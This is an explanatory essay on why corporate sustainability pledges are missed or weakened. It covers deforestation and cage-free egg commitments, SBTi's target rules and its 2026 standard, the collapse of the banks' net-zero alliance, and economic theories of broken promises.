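In 2010 the Consumer Goods Forum, an industry group whose members include Walmart, Mars and Coca-Cola, pledged to reach zero net deforestation by 2020. "Net" means that newly planted forest can make up for cleared forest. The pledge, made on behalf of some 400 retailers and manufacturers, covered supply chains for goods such as palm oil, soy and cattle.

It was clear before the deadline that the Forum would miss it, and Global Canopy published *Consumer Goods Forum will not achieve deforestation goal* in 2019. Supply Chain Dive reported that CDP had studied 22 companies and found that none could trace all of its palm oil, soy or cattle to their source. A company that doesn't know which farm grew its soy can't know whether the farmer cleared forest to plant it, so these companies could not have shown that they had kept the promise.

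When 2020 came, some companies reported progress, but none could say it had removed deforestation from its supply chain, according to *Hundreds of Companies Promised to Help Save Forests. Did They?* The Forum's sustainability director, Didier Bergeret, said that many others hadn't tried. Companies did much worse on this pledge than on the emissions targets, but nobody can say how close each one came, because the group made the pledge jointly and most members never had a figure of their own to report.

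The Forum responded with a new initiative, the Forest Positive Coalition of Action, which FoodNavigator's *Food giants launch new deforestation pledge after missing 2020 objectives* (2020) covered that September. Three years later the coalition had 21 members (The Consumer Goods Forum, 2023). Frances Seymour of the World Resources Institute, an environmental think tank, told Just Food that the Forum was resetting its agenda after the missed goal, but that the contents of the new plan were a step forward. The 21 companies that volunteered will probably do more than the 400 that their trade body had committed, but the change left most of the original membership outside the new effort.

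### Cage-free eggs by 2025

Over the past decade, campaigners have persuaded more than 2,750 companies to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Many of the pledges name a year by which all of the company's eggs will be cage-free. Two campaign groups track the pledges, and their latest counts look hard to reconcile.

| | Open Wing Alliance | EggTrack |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | A coalition of 95 animal advocacy groups | The charity Compassion in World Farming |
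| Pledges counted | Those due in 2024 or earlier | 415 due in 2025 |
| Share fulfilled | 92% by July 2025 | 48% in the latest report |

The first figure comes from Sarfas (2025), in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*, and the second from Foodservice Footprint's *Egg challenge not quite cracked*. Much of the gap is because they cover different deadlines. Food Turkey (2024) reported that almost 40% of all cage-free policies had a 2025 deadline. The 92% figure excludes all of those. Companies have also had more time to fulfill the older pledges. A company that promised to finish by 2020 and finished in 2023 counts as having fulfilled its pledge in the 2025 tally, so companies that missed 2025 deadlines may still fulfill some of those pledges late.

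Sarfas wrote that the record up to 2024 "bodes well" for hens, when a large group of pledges was about to fall due. Fewer than half of the pledges in that group tracked by EggTrack were then fulfilled. The early record was a poor guide to the next deadline, even though the industry, the promise and the campaigners watching were the same.

The 48% makes the outcome look worse than it was, however, because it counts a company that is 99% cage-free as not having fulfilled its pledge. Among companies in EggTrack, the average transition to cage-free eggs reached 85%, up from 75% in 2023. In the UK it reached 97%, although only 31 of 49 companies had finished. Shell eggs tend to be easier to switch than egg products such as liquid and dried egg. Sodexo's UK and Ireland business had reached 99% for shell eggs but only 59% for egg products. The UK average covers only commitments on which companies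 report, so unreported commitments don't lower it.

EggTrack also records weakened pledges. Of the 852 commitments it follows, companies had postponed 61, removed the deadline from 29 and withdrawn 50, about one in six in total. In the US, the campaign group The Humane League named HP Hood, Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods for taking down their policies and not reporting, according to Ohlemeier (2026), in *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust*. It listed Hershey, Danone and Campbell's as having finished. The removed policies resemble the emissions targets that disappeared, except that a campaign group was keeping a list and published the names within a year of the deadline.

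Campaigners have a stake in the results they count, because high figures show that their method works and low ones help them press companies that are behind. Campaigners also rely largely on what companies report. But they publish failures as readily as successes, and a company that disputes their count can produce its purchasing records.

### Why companies kept the egg pledge better

The egg pledge was easier to keep and to check than the deforestation pledge. A company can ask its egg supplier how the hens live, but the forests it had promised to protect might be several steps up its supply chain. Each company had also made the egg pledge in its own name, so campaigners could compare Hershey with Land O'Lakes. The switch to cage-free housing is also hard to reverse, because makers of hen housing told the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that almost all of them had stopped selling new cages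 in North America and Europe.

None of this made success certain. Marriott and Burger King had postponed early pledges due in 2015 and 2017, and a survey at about that time found that the largest US egg producers expected most hens to still be in cages in 2025. They were only narrowly right, as nearly half of the US flock is now cage-free.

Laws on cages make it hard to say how much of this the pledges achieved. The European Union has banned battery cages since 2012, though it still allows larger "enriched" ones. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* cautions that this and similar laws in the US may account for some of the growth in corporate commitments. The Humane League's *Here Are the Food Manufacturers That Kept Their Word to Animals* (2026) counts eleven US states with restrictions on cages. Open Philanthropy has suggested that some large US chains' progress may be due mainly to state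 laws against selling eggs from caged hens. Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare* records that the supermarket chain Kroger missed its 2025 pledge even with the help of such laws.

The best evidence comes from companies that made one worldwide promise and had to keep it in very different places. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a press release from campaigners, compares what ten such companies have reported. IHG, which owns Holiday Inn, says 99.2% of its US hotels met its cage-free egg commitment in 2025, but none in Greater China did. Unilever has reached 100% cage-free eggs in Europe and North America. Its latest figure for Asia and Oceania is 7%, from 2023, and it now says it will end its commitment to reach 100% worldwide. In September 2026, Kraft Heinz issued a policy that promises cage-free eggs only in North America and Europe.

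The same managers had made the same promise for both regions, so their sincerity can't explain the difference. In Europe and much of the US, companies faced pressure from laws and years of campaigning, and they had established suppliers. In much of Asia, they faced far less pressure and cage-free eggs were harder to buy. We can't tell from this comparison how much each factor mattered. Scarce supply was a real obstacle, but it didn't prevent progress. Marriott's managed hotels in Greater China spent 59% of their egg budget on cage-free eggs in 2025, compared with 91% at those in the US.

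## The Science Based Targets initiative and the climate alliances

Campaign groups keep lists of egg pledges, which make it hard for companies to drop one quietly. The nearest equivalent for emissions pledges is the Target Dashboard, SBTi's public database. But SBTi also writes the rules that targets must meet, so it can change what a pledge requires. In March 2024 it publicly removed 239 companies' net-zero commitments, and in June 2026 it changed its rules by publishing a new standard under which net-zero targets are optional.

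### How SBTi approves a target

Suppose Northfield wants SBTi's approval. It can start by signing a letter committing it to set a target under SBTi's criteria. The Dashboard then lists Northfield as committed, although it hasn't said how much it will cut its emissions. The company has 24 months to measure its emissions, work out a target and submit it. SBTi's validators check, among other things, that the target covers enough of the company's emissions and cuts them fast enough. If they approve it, the Dashboard shows "Targets Set". If Northfield misses the deadline, the Dashboard shows "Commitment Removed", though Northfield can still submit a target later and get the label changed.

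All of this happens before the company has to cut any emissions. Version 1 of the Corporate Net-Zero Standard required companies to review their targets every five years, but SBTi acknowledges in its *Basis for Conclusions Report* (2026) that it had no standard way to assess whether companies were meeting them. Although it had a procedure for companies that filed late, it had none for companies that emitted more than their targets allowed.

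Before 2023, SBTi silently removed companies that filed late from the Dashboard, and its downloadable data kept no record of them, according to *A Dynamic View on Science-Based Targets*, a scholarly study of the scheme. A company could therefore get two years of credit for a commitment and then let it lapse unnoticed, much like the 2020 targets that disappeared.

SBTi announced in November 2022 that it would start labelling companies with overdue targets. Rives (2023), a journalist at S&P Global, attributes the change to years of criticism that SBTi lacked transparency and credibility. SBTi hoped the label would be "a major disincentive for companies to make commitments without taking action". It gave the companies until 31 July 2023, and a week after that deadline the Dashboard showed 121 removals, including Amazon's.

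The label probably encouraged some companies to submit targets. About 9% of the companies in SBTi's largest campaign did so in the last three months before the deadline, but SBTi was also sending repeated reminders then, so it's hard to say how much the label contributed.

The new rule makes older figures misleading. Georgia Tech counted 695 companies whose commitments had ended over about a decade, 531 of them after January 2023. The recent jump mostly reflects the rule rather than a sudden loss of interest, since 497 of the 531 were expired commitments that SBTi had begun to remove, and only 16 companies had withdrawn.

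### The 239 net-zero commitments

The commitments removed in March 2024 were made under a campaign called Business Ambition for 1.5°C, which signed up companies between June 2019 and October 2021, ahead of the UN climate conference in Glasgow. A company could promise to set either a near-term target alone or both a near-term and a net-zero target. Companies that promised net-zero targets had until 31 January 2024 to submit them. On 7 March SBTi removed the commitments of those that hadn't. These companies included Microsoft, Unilever, Procter & Gamble, Diageo and Marks & Spencer, according to the trade publication edie, and Walmart, according to Georgia Tech.

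News reports compare the 239 removals with different totals, and some report 284 removals instead. The figures in SBTi's final report on the campaign, *Business Ambition for 1.5°C Campaign* (2024), measure three different things.

| What happened | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Promised a net-zero target and did not submit one | 239 of 590 | 41% |
| Lost a commitment of either kind | 284 of 971 | 29% |
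| Had no target of either kind, approved or under review | 153 of 971 | 16% |

The 239 should be measured against 590, because only 590 companies in the campaign promised a net-zero target. (SBTi's report also gives the 239 as 235 in one place, which makes little difference.) Of the 1,045 companies that joined, SBTi left 75 out of its analysis. Some had merged or were waiting for rules for their industry, and others "withdrew silently" during the grace period before the labels appeared. That last group should count as failures, so the true failure rates are probably a little higher.

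About 60% of the 239 companies, or roughly 143, had near-term targets. Microsoft was one of them. In *On Science Based Targets Initiative's removal of net zero commitment*, it replied that the removal "in no way impacts" its pursuit of its goals, "which have not changed since we set them". Its main climate goal is to be carbon negative by 2030, meaning it would remove more carbon than it emits.

This is a fair answer to the claim that Microsoft had abandoned its climate goals, but the 2030 goal doesn't replace the commitment it lost. A company can become carbon negative by paying for enough carbon removal, whereas an SBTi net-zero target requires deep emissions cuts first.

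These companies had missed a deadline to file a plan. The net-zero targets themselves would have fallen due as late as 2050. A company on the list may be cutting its emissions faster than one whose target SBTi has approved, so we can't judge a company's emissions cuts from its removal.

Some companies also had a reasonable excuse. SBTi published its first net-zero standard in October 2021, the month the campaign closed, so the companies had promised to meet rules that didn't exist when they signed up. SBTi later added requirements for emissions from forests and farming. Smithfield Foods, which lost its commitment in 2023, told Rives that the new requirements had made its deadline impossible to meet. But 13 of the 14 food and staples retailers in the campaign set targets of some kind, so the requirements can't have made that impossible for every company that sells food.

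The share of companies that set targets also varied by country, from all 20 in Finland and all 11 in Italy to 5 of 18 in Pakistan. Some companies evidently were willing to set targets but lacked the data or expertise.

Some companies told SBTi they had lost track of their commitments when staff left, or hadn't known about them until the final reminders arrived. A company that forgets a public promise within a few years can't have put anyone senior in charge of it. In SBTi's survey of companies in the campaign, 35% said that uncertainty about whether they could achieve a net-zero target was a barrier to setting one, even though they had already announced the ambition.

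About 84% of that survey's 239 respondents had set a target. These were not the same 239 companies that lost their commitments. SBTi also heard from 62 companies that had missed the deadline, and 92% said they still intended to submit targets. I would give that little weight, since they had said the same thing when they joined.

### The dispute over carbon credits

A month after the removals, SBTi's board tried to make supply-chain targets easier to meet. On 9 April 2024 it announced that SBTi "has decided to extend" the use of environmental attribute certificates, which include carbon credits, to scope 3 emissions (SBTi, 2024). A carbon credit represents a tonne of emissions that a project elsewhere, such as a protected forest, has avoided or removed. If Northfield had to cut its supply-chain emissions by 100,000 tonnes, it might buy 100,000 credits and report that it had met the target,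 while its suppliers emitted as much as before. If the forest would have been left standing without the project, the credits would not represent any real reduction in emissions.

In a letter quoted in *Corporate climate pledge weakened by carbon offsets move* (2024), by the news agency AFP, SBTi staff wrote that the board had acted without adequate consultation and had defied science. They warned against SBTi becoming "a greenwashing platform" and called on the chief executive and the board to resign. Gilles Dufrasne of the think tank Carbon Market Watch, who sat on SBTi's technical advisory group, called the decision "pretty much a coup from the board". According to NewClimate Institute's *The SBTi Board's statement on carbon credits is not grounded in science* (2024), SBTi's staff were still assessing the evidence on credits when the board announced its conclusion.

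María Mendiluce, a trustee who also ran the We Mean Business Coalition, defended the board's change, arguing that it would bring more investment into cutting supply-chain emissions. In June, the *Joint Open Letter on the Use of High-Quality Carbon Credits* (2024) backed "limited and near-term use" of credits for scope 3 and offered SBTi help with designing safeguards. The case for credits is strongest where a company has no practical way to cut a supplier's emissions soon, because it might otherwise do nothing.

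The board retreated within days. On 12 April it stated that SBTi's standards had not changed, and a week later it said it regretted that its announcement had been "open to misinterpretation" (SBTi, 2024). The announcement had used the word "decided", which seems to leave little room for misinterpretation. The chief executive, Luiz Amaral, resigned in July, citing personal reasons. At the end of that month SBTi published a review of the evidence. ESG Today's *SBTi Appears to Backtrack on Use of Carbon Credits* reported that the review cited studies suggesting that "various types of carbon credits are ineffective". SBTi described the findings as mixed, but none of the scenarios it put forward let companies buy credits instead of cutting emissions (SBTi, 2024).

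### Version 2 of the standard

Offsetting stayed out of the final standard as well. SBTi published version 2 on 11 June 2026, after two public consultations and a trial with 52 companies. It takes effect on 31 January 2027, and companies can keep submitting targets under the old rules for a year after that, according to SBTi's *Main Changes Document* (2026). The table draws on SBTi's own account and on *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0* (Hans and Mooldijk, 2026), which compares version 2 with version 1.3.1.

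| | Version 1.3.1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Net-zero target | Required | Optional |
| Carbon credits in place of cuts | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Near-term scope 3 coverage | At least 67% of scope 3 emissions | Each category that makes up 5% or more, with some exclusions |
| Approval by the company's highest governing body | Not required | Required |
| Transition plan | Not required | Required |
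| Progress check at the end of a target | No standard procedure | Required every five years |

The first row, seemingly the biggest concession in Version 2, mostly extends an existing option to companies using the main standard. Companies could already get approval for near-term targets alone under a separate set of criteria, which is how Microsoft and Walmart stayed on the Dashboard.

More importantly, SBTi now expects companies to pursue targets on a "best-efforts" basis. A company that misses a target can set a new one and remain in the scheme if it used every means available to cut emissions and is open about what stopped it. SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* (2026), a set of answers to common questions, explains that this already applies to targets set under version 1, including those due in 2030.

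Suppose Northfield emits 70,000 tonnes in 2030 instead of the 58,000 it promised. It then sets a new target on a straight line from 70,000 to zero in 2050. (This ignores the small amount it may still emit in 2050, and version 2's requirement to set separate targets for scopes 1 and 2.) Its limit for 2035 is 52,500 tonnes. If it had met its first target, the same method would have given a limit of 43,500. Northfield now has to cut more each year than it otherwise would, but even if it follows the new line exactly, it will emit 120,000 tonnes more between 2030 and 2050 than if it had started from 58,000.

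SBTi's first draft included a method that would have dealt with this by requiring steeper cuts from companies that had used too much of their carbon budget. In the consultation, 47% of respondents preferred the simpler straight-line method and 31% preferred the budget method, which many considered too complex. SBTi kept the budget idea only in an option for companies with long-lived equipment. It also plans to require minimum progress before a company can set its next target, which should limit how often a company can miss a target and start again.

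### Was the standard loosened or corrected?

Hans and Mooldijk of the NewClimate Institute welcome much of version 2 but worry that it offers companies so many choices that two in the same industry could set very different targets and receive the same approval. They fear that SBTi will become a "mobilisation" campaign that brings in as many companies as possible instead of singling out the best.

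SBTi's explanations partly support this. Its first draft required companies to commit publicly to net zero before SBTi would approve their targets. In the second consultation, 86% of respondents supported public disclosure of net-zero ambitions, but SBTi dropped the requirement, citing legal risks and "potential barriers to adoption". Three-quarters of the responses to each consultation came from industry.

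SBTi also gave way on clean electricity. The second draft would have made large users match a growing share of their consumption with clean power generated in the same hour, starting at 50% in 2030. Certificates from a solar farm would no longer have counted toward the electricity a factory used at night. Most companies objected, mainly because the tools were missing or expensive. Some argued that the rule would discourage long-term contracts with new wind and solar farms. SBTi acknowledges that it had not been able to systematically assess the quality of the sources behind the technical objections. It still made matching optional, required large users to report their figures, and then called for evidence.

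There is also a good case that SBTi was correcting an unworkable standard. When 41% of the companies that promised net-zero targets fail to submit any, the rules may be partly at fault. Alberto Carrillo Pineda, SBTi's chief technical officer, told S&P Global (2026) that the revision is meant to balance what companies can implement with what cuts emissions. SBTi found that the 67% threshold in the old scope 3 rule often led companies to include the emissions that were easiest to cut and leave out larger sources. The new rule makes that harder, although Hans and Mooldijk point out that some companies may be able to exclude emissions from customers using their products. For Northfield, those would include emissions from the electricity its refrigerators use.

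Dropping the public commitment can be defended in a similar way. The campaign had asked companies to commit before they had a plan, and many never produced one. Under version 2, a company's board must approve the target before SBTi sees it. This change should reduce the number of empty promises, but it will also leave outsiders with fewer commitments to check.

Each explanation is probably right about some of the changes. The scope 3 rule looks like a correction. The retreat on hourly matching looks more like a concession, since SBTi made it before settling whether the objections were sound. The best-efforts rule is harder to judge. Its timing is suspicious, because it excuses companies from 2030 targets that many are likely to miss. But SBTi previously had no standard procedure for catching those companies, so the rule may also make missed targets harder to hide.

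SBTi could probably have set stricter criteria and still grown. When it tightened its criteria in 2019, 94 of the 500 companies in the scheme ended their commitments, according to Georgia Tech. Yet the number with approved targets grew from 164 in late 2018 to more than 6,600 six years later. SBTi was not simply trying to please companies, because it did not allow carbon credits even though its board had announced that it would and a major business coalition had welcomed the plan.

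### The banks' and asset managers' alliances

SBTi approves targets one company at a time, but in finance, competitors made climate pledges together. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a UN-backed group founded in April 2021, had nearly 150 members holding more than 40% of the world's banking assets at its peak, according to Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025). Members pledged to align their lending and investments with net-zero emissions by 2050. Most of the emissions connected with a bank come from the companies it finances, so this pledge covers far more than the bank's own offices.

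Banks began leaving the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. Six major US banks quit, including JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Bank of America, and Canadian and Japanese lenders followed, Terra Daily reported. Major British members also left. In April 2025 the alliance gave members more flexible guidance on setting targets. In August it paused its activities and asked members whether to replace the alliance with a set of published guidance (UNEP FI, 2025). They voted in favour, and it ceased operations on 3 October.

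Some US lawmakers had alleged that membership breached antitrust law, as Insurance Journal (2025) notes. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. A bank that decides by itself to lend less to coal companies is making an ordinary business decision. If 150 banks agree to do so, a coal company may struggle to borrow anywhere, and its lawyers can call the agreement a boycott. The banks had promised to align their portfolios with a climate goal, which is not the same as agreeing to refuse particular customers, but a bank might leave simply to avoid having to argue the point in court. (Chatbot subscribers brought a similar complaint against AI developers in 2026.)

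It's hard to separate the legal threat from the politics. The departures came soon after the election, and Trump had campaigned on expanding oil and gas production, so banks had reason to expect both more hostile officials and more profitable fossil-fuel business. Antitrust gave them a respectable reason to leave, whichever mattered more.

The asset managers kept their alliance but dropped its central commitment. ESG Dive reported that the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative suspended its activities in January 2025, shortly after losing BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. That October, the initiative announced that it would no longer ask members to commit to aligning their portfolios with net zero by 2050. Bloomberg Law's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025) reported its explanation that the change reflected "jurisdictional realities" and would accommodate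 members from more markets.

A bank that left the alliance could keep its own climate targets, and the guidance for setting them is still available, so we can't infer from the closure how many banks gave up on net zero. But pledging together had made each bank's promise depend on what the others did. After the largest American members left, the remaining banks faced the same legal risk in a smaller group, with less influence over the companies they financed. SBTi's scheme kept growing over the same period, reaching more than 11,000 companies by June 2026. Its members had made no promises to one another, so a company could keep its target however many of its competitors left.

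## Why promises weaken as their deadlines approach

Banks left their climate alliance partly because other banks were leaving. That can't explain why Coca-Cola lowered its packaging goal, or why 320 companies stopped reporting on their 2020 emissions targets. Economists and sociologists have several explanations for broken promises, and more than one may apply to the same company. We can often tell these explanations apart by which promises they predict will slip and when.

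| Why the promise weakens | Where it should happen most |
|---|---|
| The credit comes at the announcement and the costs come later | Where a miss is unlikely to get publicity |
| Other people have already acted on the promise (time inconsistency) | Just after suppliers, customers or lawmakers have done what the company wanted |
| Costs feel larger once they are immediate (present bias) | In repeated short delays, even of work the managers want done |
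| The managers who made the promise have left | Soon after a change of chief executive |
| The company learns the cost late, or starts late | In the last few years before the deadline |
| The company can't deliver without others | At many companies at once, after an outside event |
| The company made the promise for show | From the start, whatever the deadline |

### Credit now, costs later

Suppose a company gains $5 million from announcing a pledge, through better ratings and friendlier press. Keeping the pledge will cost it $10 million in year ten, and a publicized miss will cost it $20 million. The company discounts future costs at 10% a year, so $10 million in year ten is equivalent to $10 million/1.1¹⁰, or about $3.9 million, today. This is less than the company gains, so it can announce the pledge and sincerely intend to keep it.

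By year ten the company has already received its benefit of 5, and nobody can take it back. It now compares the 10 it would spend on delivery with an expected penalty of 20 × *p*, where *p* is the chance that a miss gets publicity. Delivering is the better choice only if *p* is more than one half. Of the 88 companies that reported missing their 2020 targets, 3 got news coverage for it. At that rate the expected penalty is 20 × 3/88, or about 0.7, which is far less than 10, so the company misses its target.

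The company in this example misses its pledge even though nobody lies and nothing unexpected happens. A manager who worked out the year-ten comparison at the start would foresee the miss, and would have even more reason to announce the pledge, because breaking it costs only about 0.3 in today's money. Outsiders can't tell this manager from one who expects to keep the pledge, since both make the same announcement.

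Companies discount future costs, so the later a promise falls due, the less it weighs on the decision to make it. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a cost of 10 due in five years would be equivalent to 6.2 today, which is too much for a company that meant to pay it to make the promise. If the same cost fell due in 30 years, it would be equivalent to only 0.6. Companies can therefore sincerely promise to do things in the distant future that they would not promise to do soon.

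Earnings targets show how managers behave when missing a target brings penalties. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2023), an earlier version of their study of 2020 targets, cites research linking missed earnings targets to falling share prices, smaller bonuses for chief executives and a higher chance that they lose their jobs. Managers will even manipulate their accounts to avoid a miss. Many of the same executives are responsible for emissions targets, so they probably treat the two kinds of target differently because the penalties differ. The comparison also suggests that harsher penalties for missing emissions targets would lead to some false reports as well as some real cuts in emissions.

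However, the calculation predicts more missed targets than companies reported. With *p* at 3 in 88, any company with a delivery cost above 0.7 should have missed its 2020 target, but 61% reported success. Some of those reports may be wrong. More likely, many of the cuts were cheap or even saved money on energy, or managers cared about more than publicity.

Not all companies get their reward first, either. Share prices fall slightly when companies announce emissions targets, and they fall further for companies whose targets investors have most reason to believe. Jiang and colleagues found that companies might announce targets anyway, partly because a target can protect them against later regulation. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed its climate disclosure rule, shares in companies that already had targets fell less than shares in other companies.

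The other reason is how executives are paid. Among companies whose shares fell at the announcement, only those that tied pay to environmental and social goals later significantly cut their emissions relative to their size. Tying pay to these goals moves part of the reward from announcing a pledge to meeting it. But companies that already plan to cut emissions may also be more likely to pay executives this way, so we can't conclude that the pay alone caused the cuts.

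### Time inconsistency and present bias

A company may also break a promise because the promise has already had its intended effect. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed how a patient, well-informed and well-meaning government can do the same. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain. The government announces that it will not build dams to protect any houses there. People know, however, that once the houses exist, the government will prefer building dams to letting the houses flood, so they build there anyway and the government then builds the dams.

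Kydland and Prescott call a policy *consistent* if, at every stage, the policymaker's decision is the best one given what has already happened and given that later decisions will follow the same principle. The best plan can fail this test, as a simplified version of their two-period case shows. Let *x* be what people do now, *d* what the government does later, and *S*(*x*, *d*) a measure of how well things turn out. People act on the *d* they expect, so *x* = *X*(*d*). If the government could bind itself in advance, it would choose *d* so that

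∂*S*/∂*d* + (∂*S*/∂*x*) × *X*′(*d*) = 0.

The second term is the value of the promise's influence on other people. Once they have acted, *x* is fixed and the term disappears. The government's best choice of *d* then satisfies ∂*S*/∂*d* = 0, and it generally differs from the original one. This is *time inconsistency*, in which the best plan at the start is no longer best later, even though the government's goals and the facts have not changed.

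Companies can face the same problem. Northfield might promise to buy low-carbon steel from 2030 so that a steelmaker will build a plant to make it. Once the plant exists, Northfield can threaten to buy ordinary steel unless it gets a discount. A steelmaker that foresees this will not build without a contract, so the promise alone achieves nothing. Northfield has a reason to keep its promise if it will need other suppliers to trust it later.

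The cocoa industry's child-labour pledge fits this pattern. Once US legislators had settled for the pledge instead of a labelling law, the industry had much of what it wanted, and it missed the first deadline. But it might have missed it anyway, because certifying farms across two countries was hard.

*Present bias* can look similar from outside, but it comes from a change in how people weigh their own costs. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin describe a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. Asked on 1 February, almost everyone would choose the seven hours, but when 1 April comes, most would put the work off.

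In the standard model, an immediate cost counts in full, while a cost *k* periods away is multiplied by *βδ*ᵏ. *δ* is the ordinary discount factor, and *β* further reduces all future costs. Suppose someone must choose between seven hours of work on 1 April and eight hours on a later date, with *β* = 0.8 and, for simplicity, *δ* = 1. On 1 February the two options feel like 5.6 and 6.4 hours, so they prefer the earlier date. On 1 April the options feel like 7 and 6.4 hours, so they prefer the later one. With *β* = 1 the preference would never reverse. O'Donoghue and Rabin call people *naive* if they don't foresee the reversal. A naive manager could sincerely plan every autumn to replace the boilers the next year.

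The two problems need different remedies. Even a patient government would build the dams, and Kydland and Prescott state that the trouble is "not due to myopia". The remedy in that case is a binding rule, such as a ban on building in the flood plain or, for Northfield and the steelmaker, a contract. A series of small deadlines may help someone with present bias more, because it leaves no large task to put off.

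There is little evidence that present bias explains why companies break their pledges. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, warn that economists are sometimes too quick to blame it for behaviour that has other causes, such as prices or differing tastes. They also stress that present bias depends on when people experience costs and benefits, which may not be when money changes hands. A company doesn't experience anything when it pays for a boiler, so the bias would have to work through its managers, who might find it unpleasant to fight for the budget.

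### Managers who leave before the deadline

Chief executives often leave before their companies' promises fall due. Among companies in 13 stock market indices, chief executives who left in 2025 had served 7.1 years on average, according to Russell Reynolds Associates' *Global CEO Turnover Index*. At that rate, a company that promised in 2021 to reach net zero by 2050 would have about four chief executives over that period. The NZ Herald estimated from companies' own histories that most of the businesses it examined might have at least four before their net-zero dates, and that the cement maker LafargeHolcim might have more than ten.

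The average tenure of departing chief executives varies a lot. It was 10.0 years for those who left in the first quarter of 2026, up from 6.6 a year earlier, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Global CEO Turnover Index* (2026). *When Stable CEO Turnover Masks a Deeper Risk* (Ekdahl, 2026) gives an average of 9.0 for the first half of the year. Even at the higher averages, a chief executive may not still be in office for a target ten years away. These averages also measure complete terms. Someone who makes a promise halfway through a seven-year term has about three and a half years left, so even a five-year target may fall to a successor.

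A chief executive who makes a promise and then leaves gets the credit for it, but the successor has to fulfil it. The successor can also drop it more easily, because someone else made it. If this explains much of why pledges slip, we would expect companies to weaken them soon after changing chief executives. The best-known cases are mixed. Shell changed chief executives between setting its 2035 target and retiring it, but Bernard Looney ran bp both when it announced its 40% production cut in 2020 and when it weakened the plan in 2023.

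The 2020 targets suggest that short chief executive tenures do less damage to pledges than one might expect. The companies promised average cuts of about 24%, at about 3% a year, so a typical target ran for roughly eight years from its base year. Many chief executives must have left in that time, yet most companies reported success. Better evidence would come from comparing companies that changed chief executive before the deadline with similar companies that didn't.

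### Costs that companies discover late

A company can make a promise impossible to keep by starting too late. Suppose Northfield could make its 42,000-tonne cut by refitting ten factories, saving 4,200 tonnes at each. Its contractors can refit three a year. If work starts two years before the deadline, they will finish six, and Northfield will still emit 74,800 tonnes instead of the 58,000 it promised. The target became unreachable when Northfield missed the last possible starting date, even though it would look as if it had suddenly become unrealistic.

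Companies often have good reasons to wait. Boilers and furnaces last for decades, and Lazard's *Behind Schedule* points out that replacing them as they wear out makes the transition cheaper. Clean technology may also get cheaper, or a government may decide to subsidise it. *Corporate net zero targets* (Dietz and Hastreiter, 2026) describes this kind of waiting as a *real option*, in which the company sets its target but postpones the expensive decisions until it knows more. The risk is that the company gets bad news when it has little time left to respond.

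Companies that missed their 2020 targets often fell behind late. Jiang and colleagues compared each company's progress with a straight line from its base year to its 2020 target. Among companies that went on to report failure, the share behind schedule jumped in 2019, before the pandemic. Companies whose targets disappeared had tended to fall behind earlier. This may be because companies that see trouble early have time to drop the target quietly. However, a company that always planned to make its cuts at the end would also count as behind schedule.

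Finnair is one of the companies that could foresee missing a target. By 2019 it had made only 54% of the improvement it had promised for 2013 to 2020, while a steady pace would have taken it to 86%. In its report for that year, Finnair called the target "ambitious" and "estimated to be unreachable during the coming year". So although Finnair had made large gains since 2005, it probably missed this target before it stopped mentioning it.

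Late surprises can't explain most of the disappearances, however, because 85% of them happened before 2020. Such surprises also don't explain why companies that discover the true cost so seldom publish it, since a company that had simply misjudged the price of clean power could say so without embarrassment.

### Promises that depend on suppliers, governments or rivals

FedEx could buy low-carbon aviation fuel only if suppliers produced it. Hyundai Motor replaced its 2020 target with ones for 2030 and 2050, partly to match the South Korean government's own targets, according to Jiang and colleagues. Neither company could have kept to its plans alone. If dependence on others is the main problem, companies that rely on the same supplier or law should slip at the same time, even if their deadlines differ. The banks that left their alliance after the 2024 US election roughly fit this pattern.

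Governments also have a time-inconsistency problem. A government might promise a high carbon tax in 2035 so that companies build clean factories now. Once the companies have built them, the tax has less left to achieve, and voters would rather not pay it. Companies that expect the government to break its promise won't build the factories.

Companies' pledges can reduce this problem. Acharya, Engle and Wang (2025) built an economic model in which large companies' commitments encourage others to develop and adopt clean technology. That lowers the carbon tax the government will need later, which makes its promise to impose the tax more believable. The companies in the model can make these commitments purely for profit. The same reasoning suggests that if a few large companies withdraw, others may follow, because clean technology then develops more slowly and the remaining promises become more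 expensive to keep.

Companies can also easily blame missed pledges on their dependence on others, because outsiders rarely know how hard a company tried. The best check is to compare companies that face the same obstacle. In Greater China, Marriott's managed hotels reported far more progress on cage-free eggs than IHG's, though the two companies measure it differently. Limited supply was probably not the only thing holding IHG back.

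### Promises made for show

Some companies may never have connected the promise to their operations, which sociologists call *decoupling*. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt policies because outsiders expect them, then keep those policies separate from daily work so they don't interfere with it. In *The Organization of Hypocrisy*, Nils Brunsson added that talk can substitute for action. An oil company may satisfy environmentalists who want lower emissions with a pledge, and investors who want more oil with a drilling budget. The pledge may even make drilling easier by quietening critics.

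This can happen without anyone planning to deceive. The sustainability department may believe in the target while the people who buy boilers have never heard of it. That may be how some companies lost track of their SBTi commitments when staff left.

Net-zero pledges spread quickly enough to suggest that many companies were copying one another. In a sample of 1,972 large companies, Dietz and Hastreiter counted 70 with such pledges in 2019 and 1,236 in 2024. Matteo Fuoli and Annika Beelitz, of the University of Birmingham, studied the language of companies' pledges and concluded that companies often used it to manage their reputations, according to FM Business Daily's *Net zero pledges* (2025). But a company can use its pledge for publicity and also keep it, so we can't judge from the language alone what happened to emissions.

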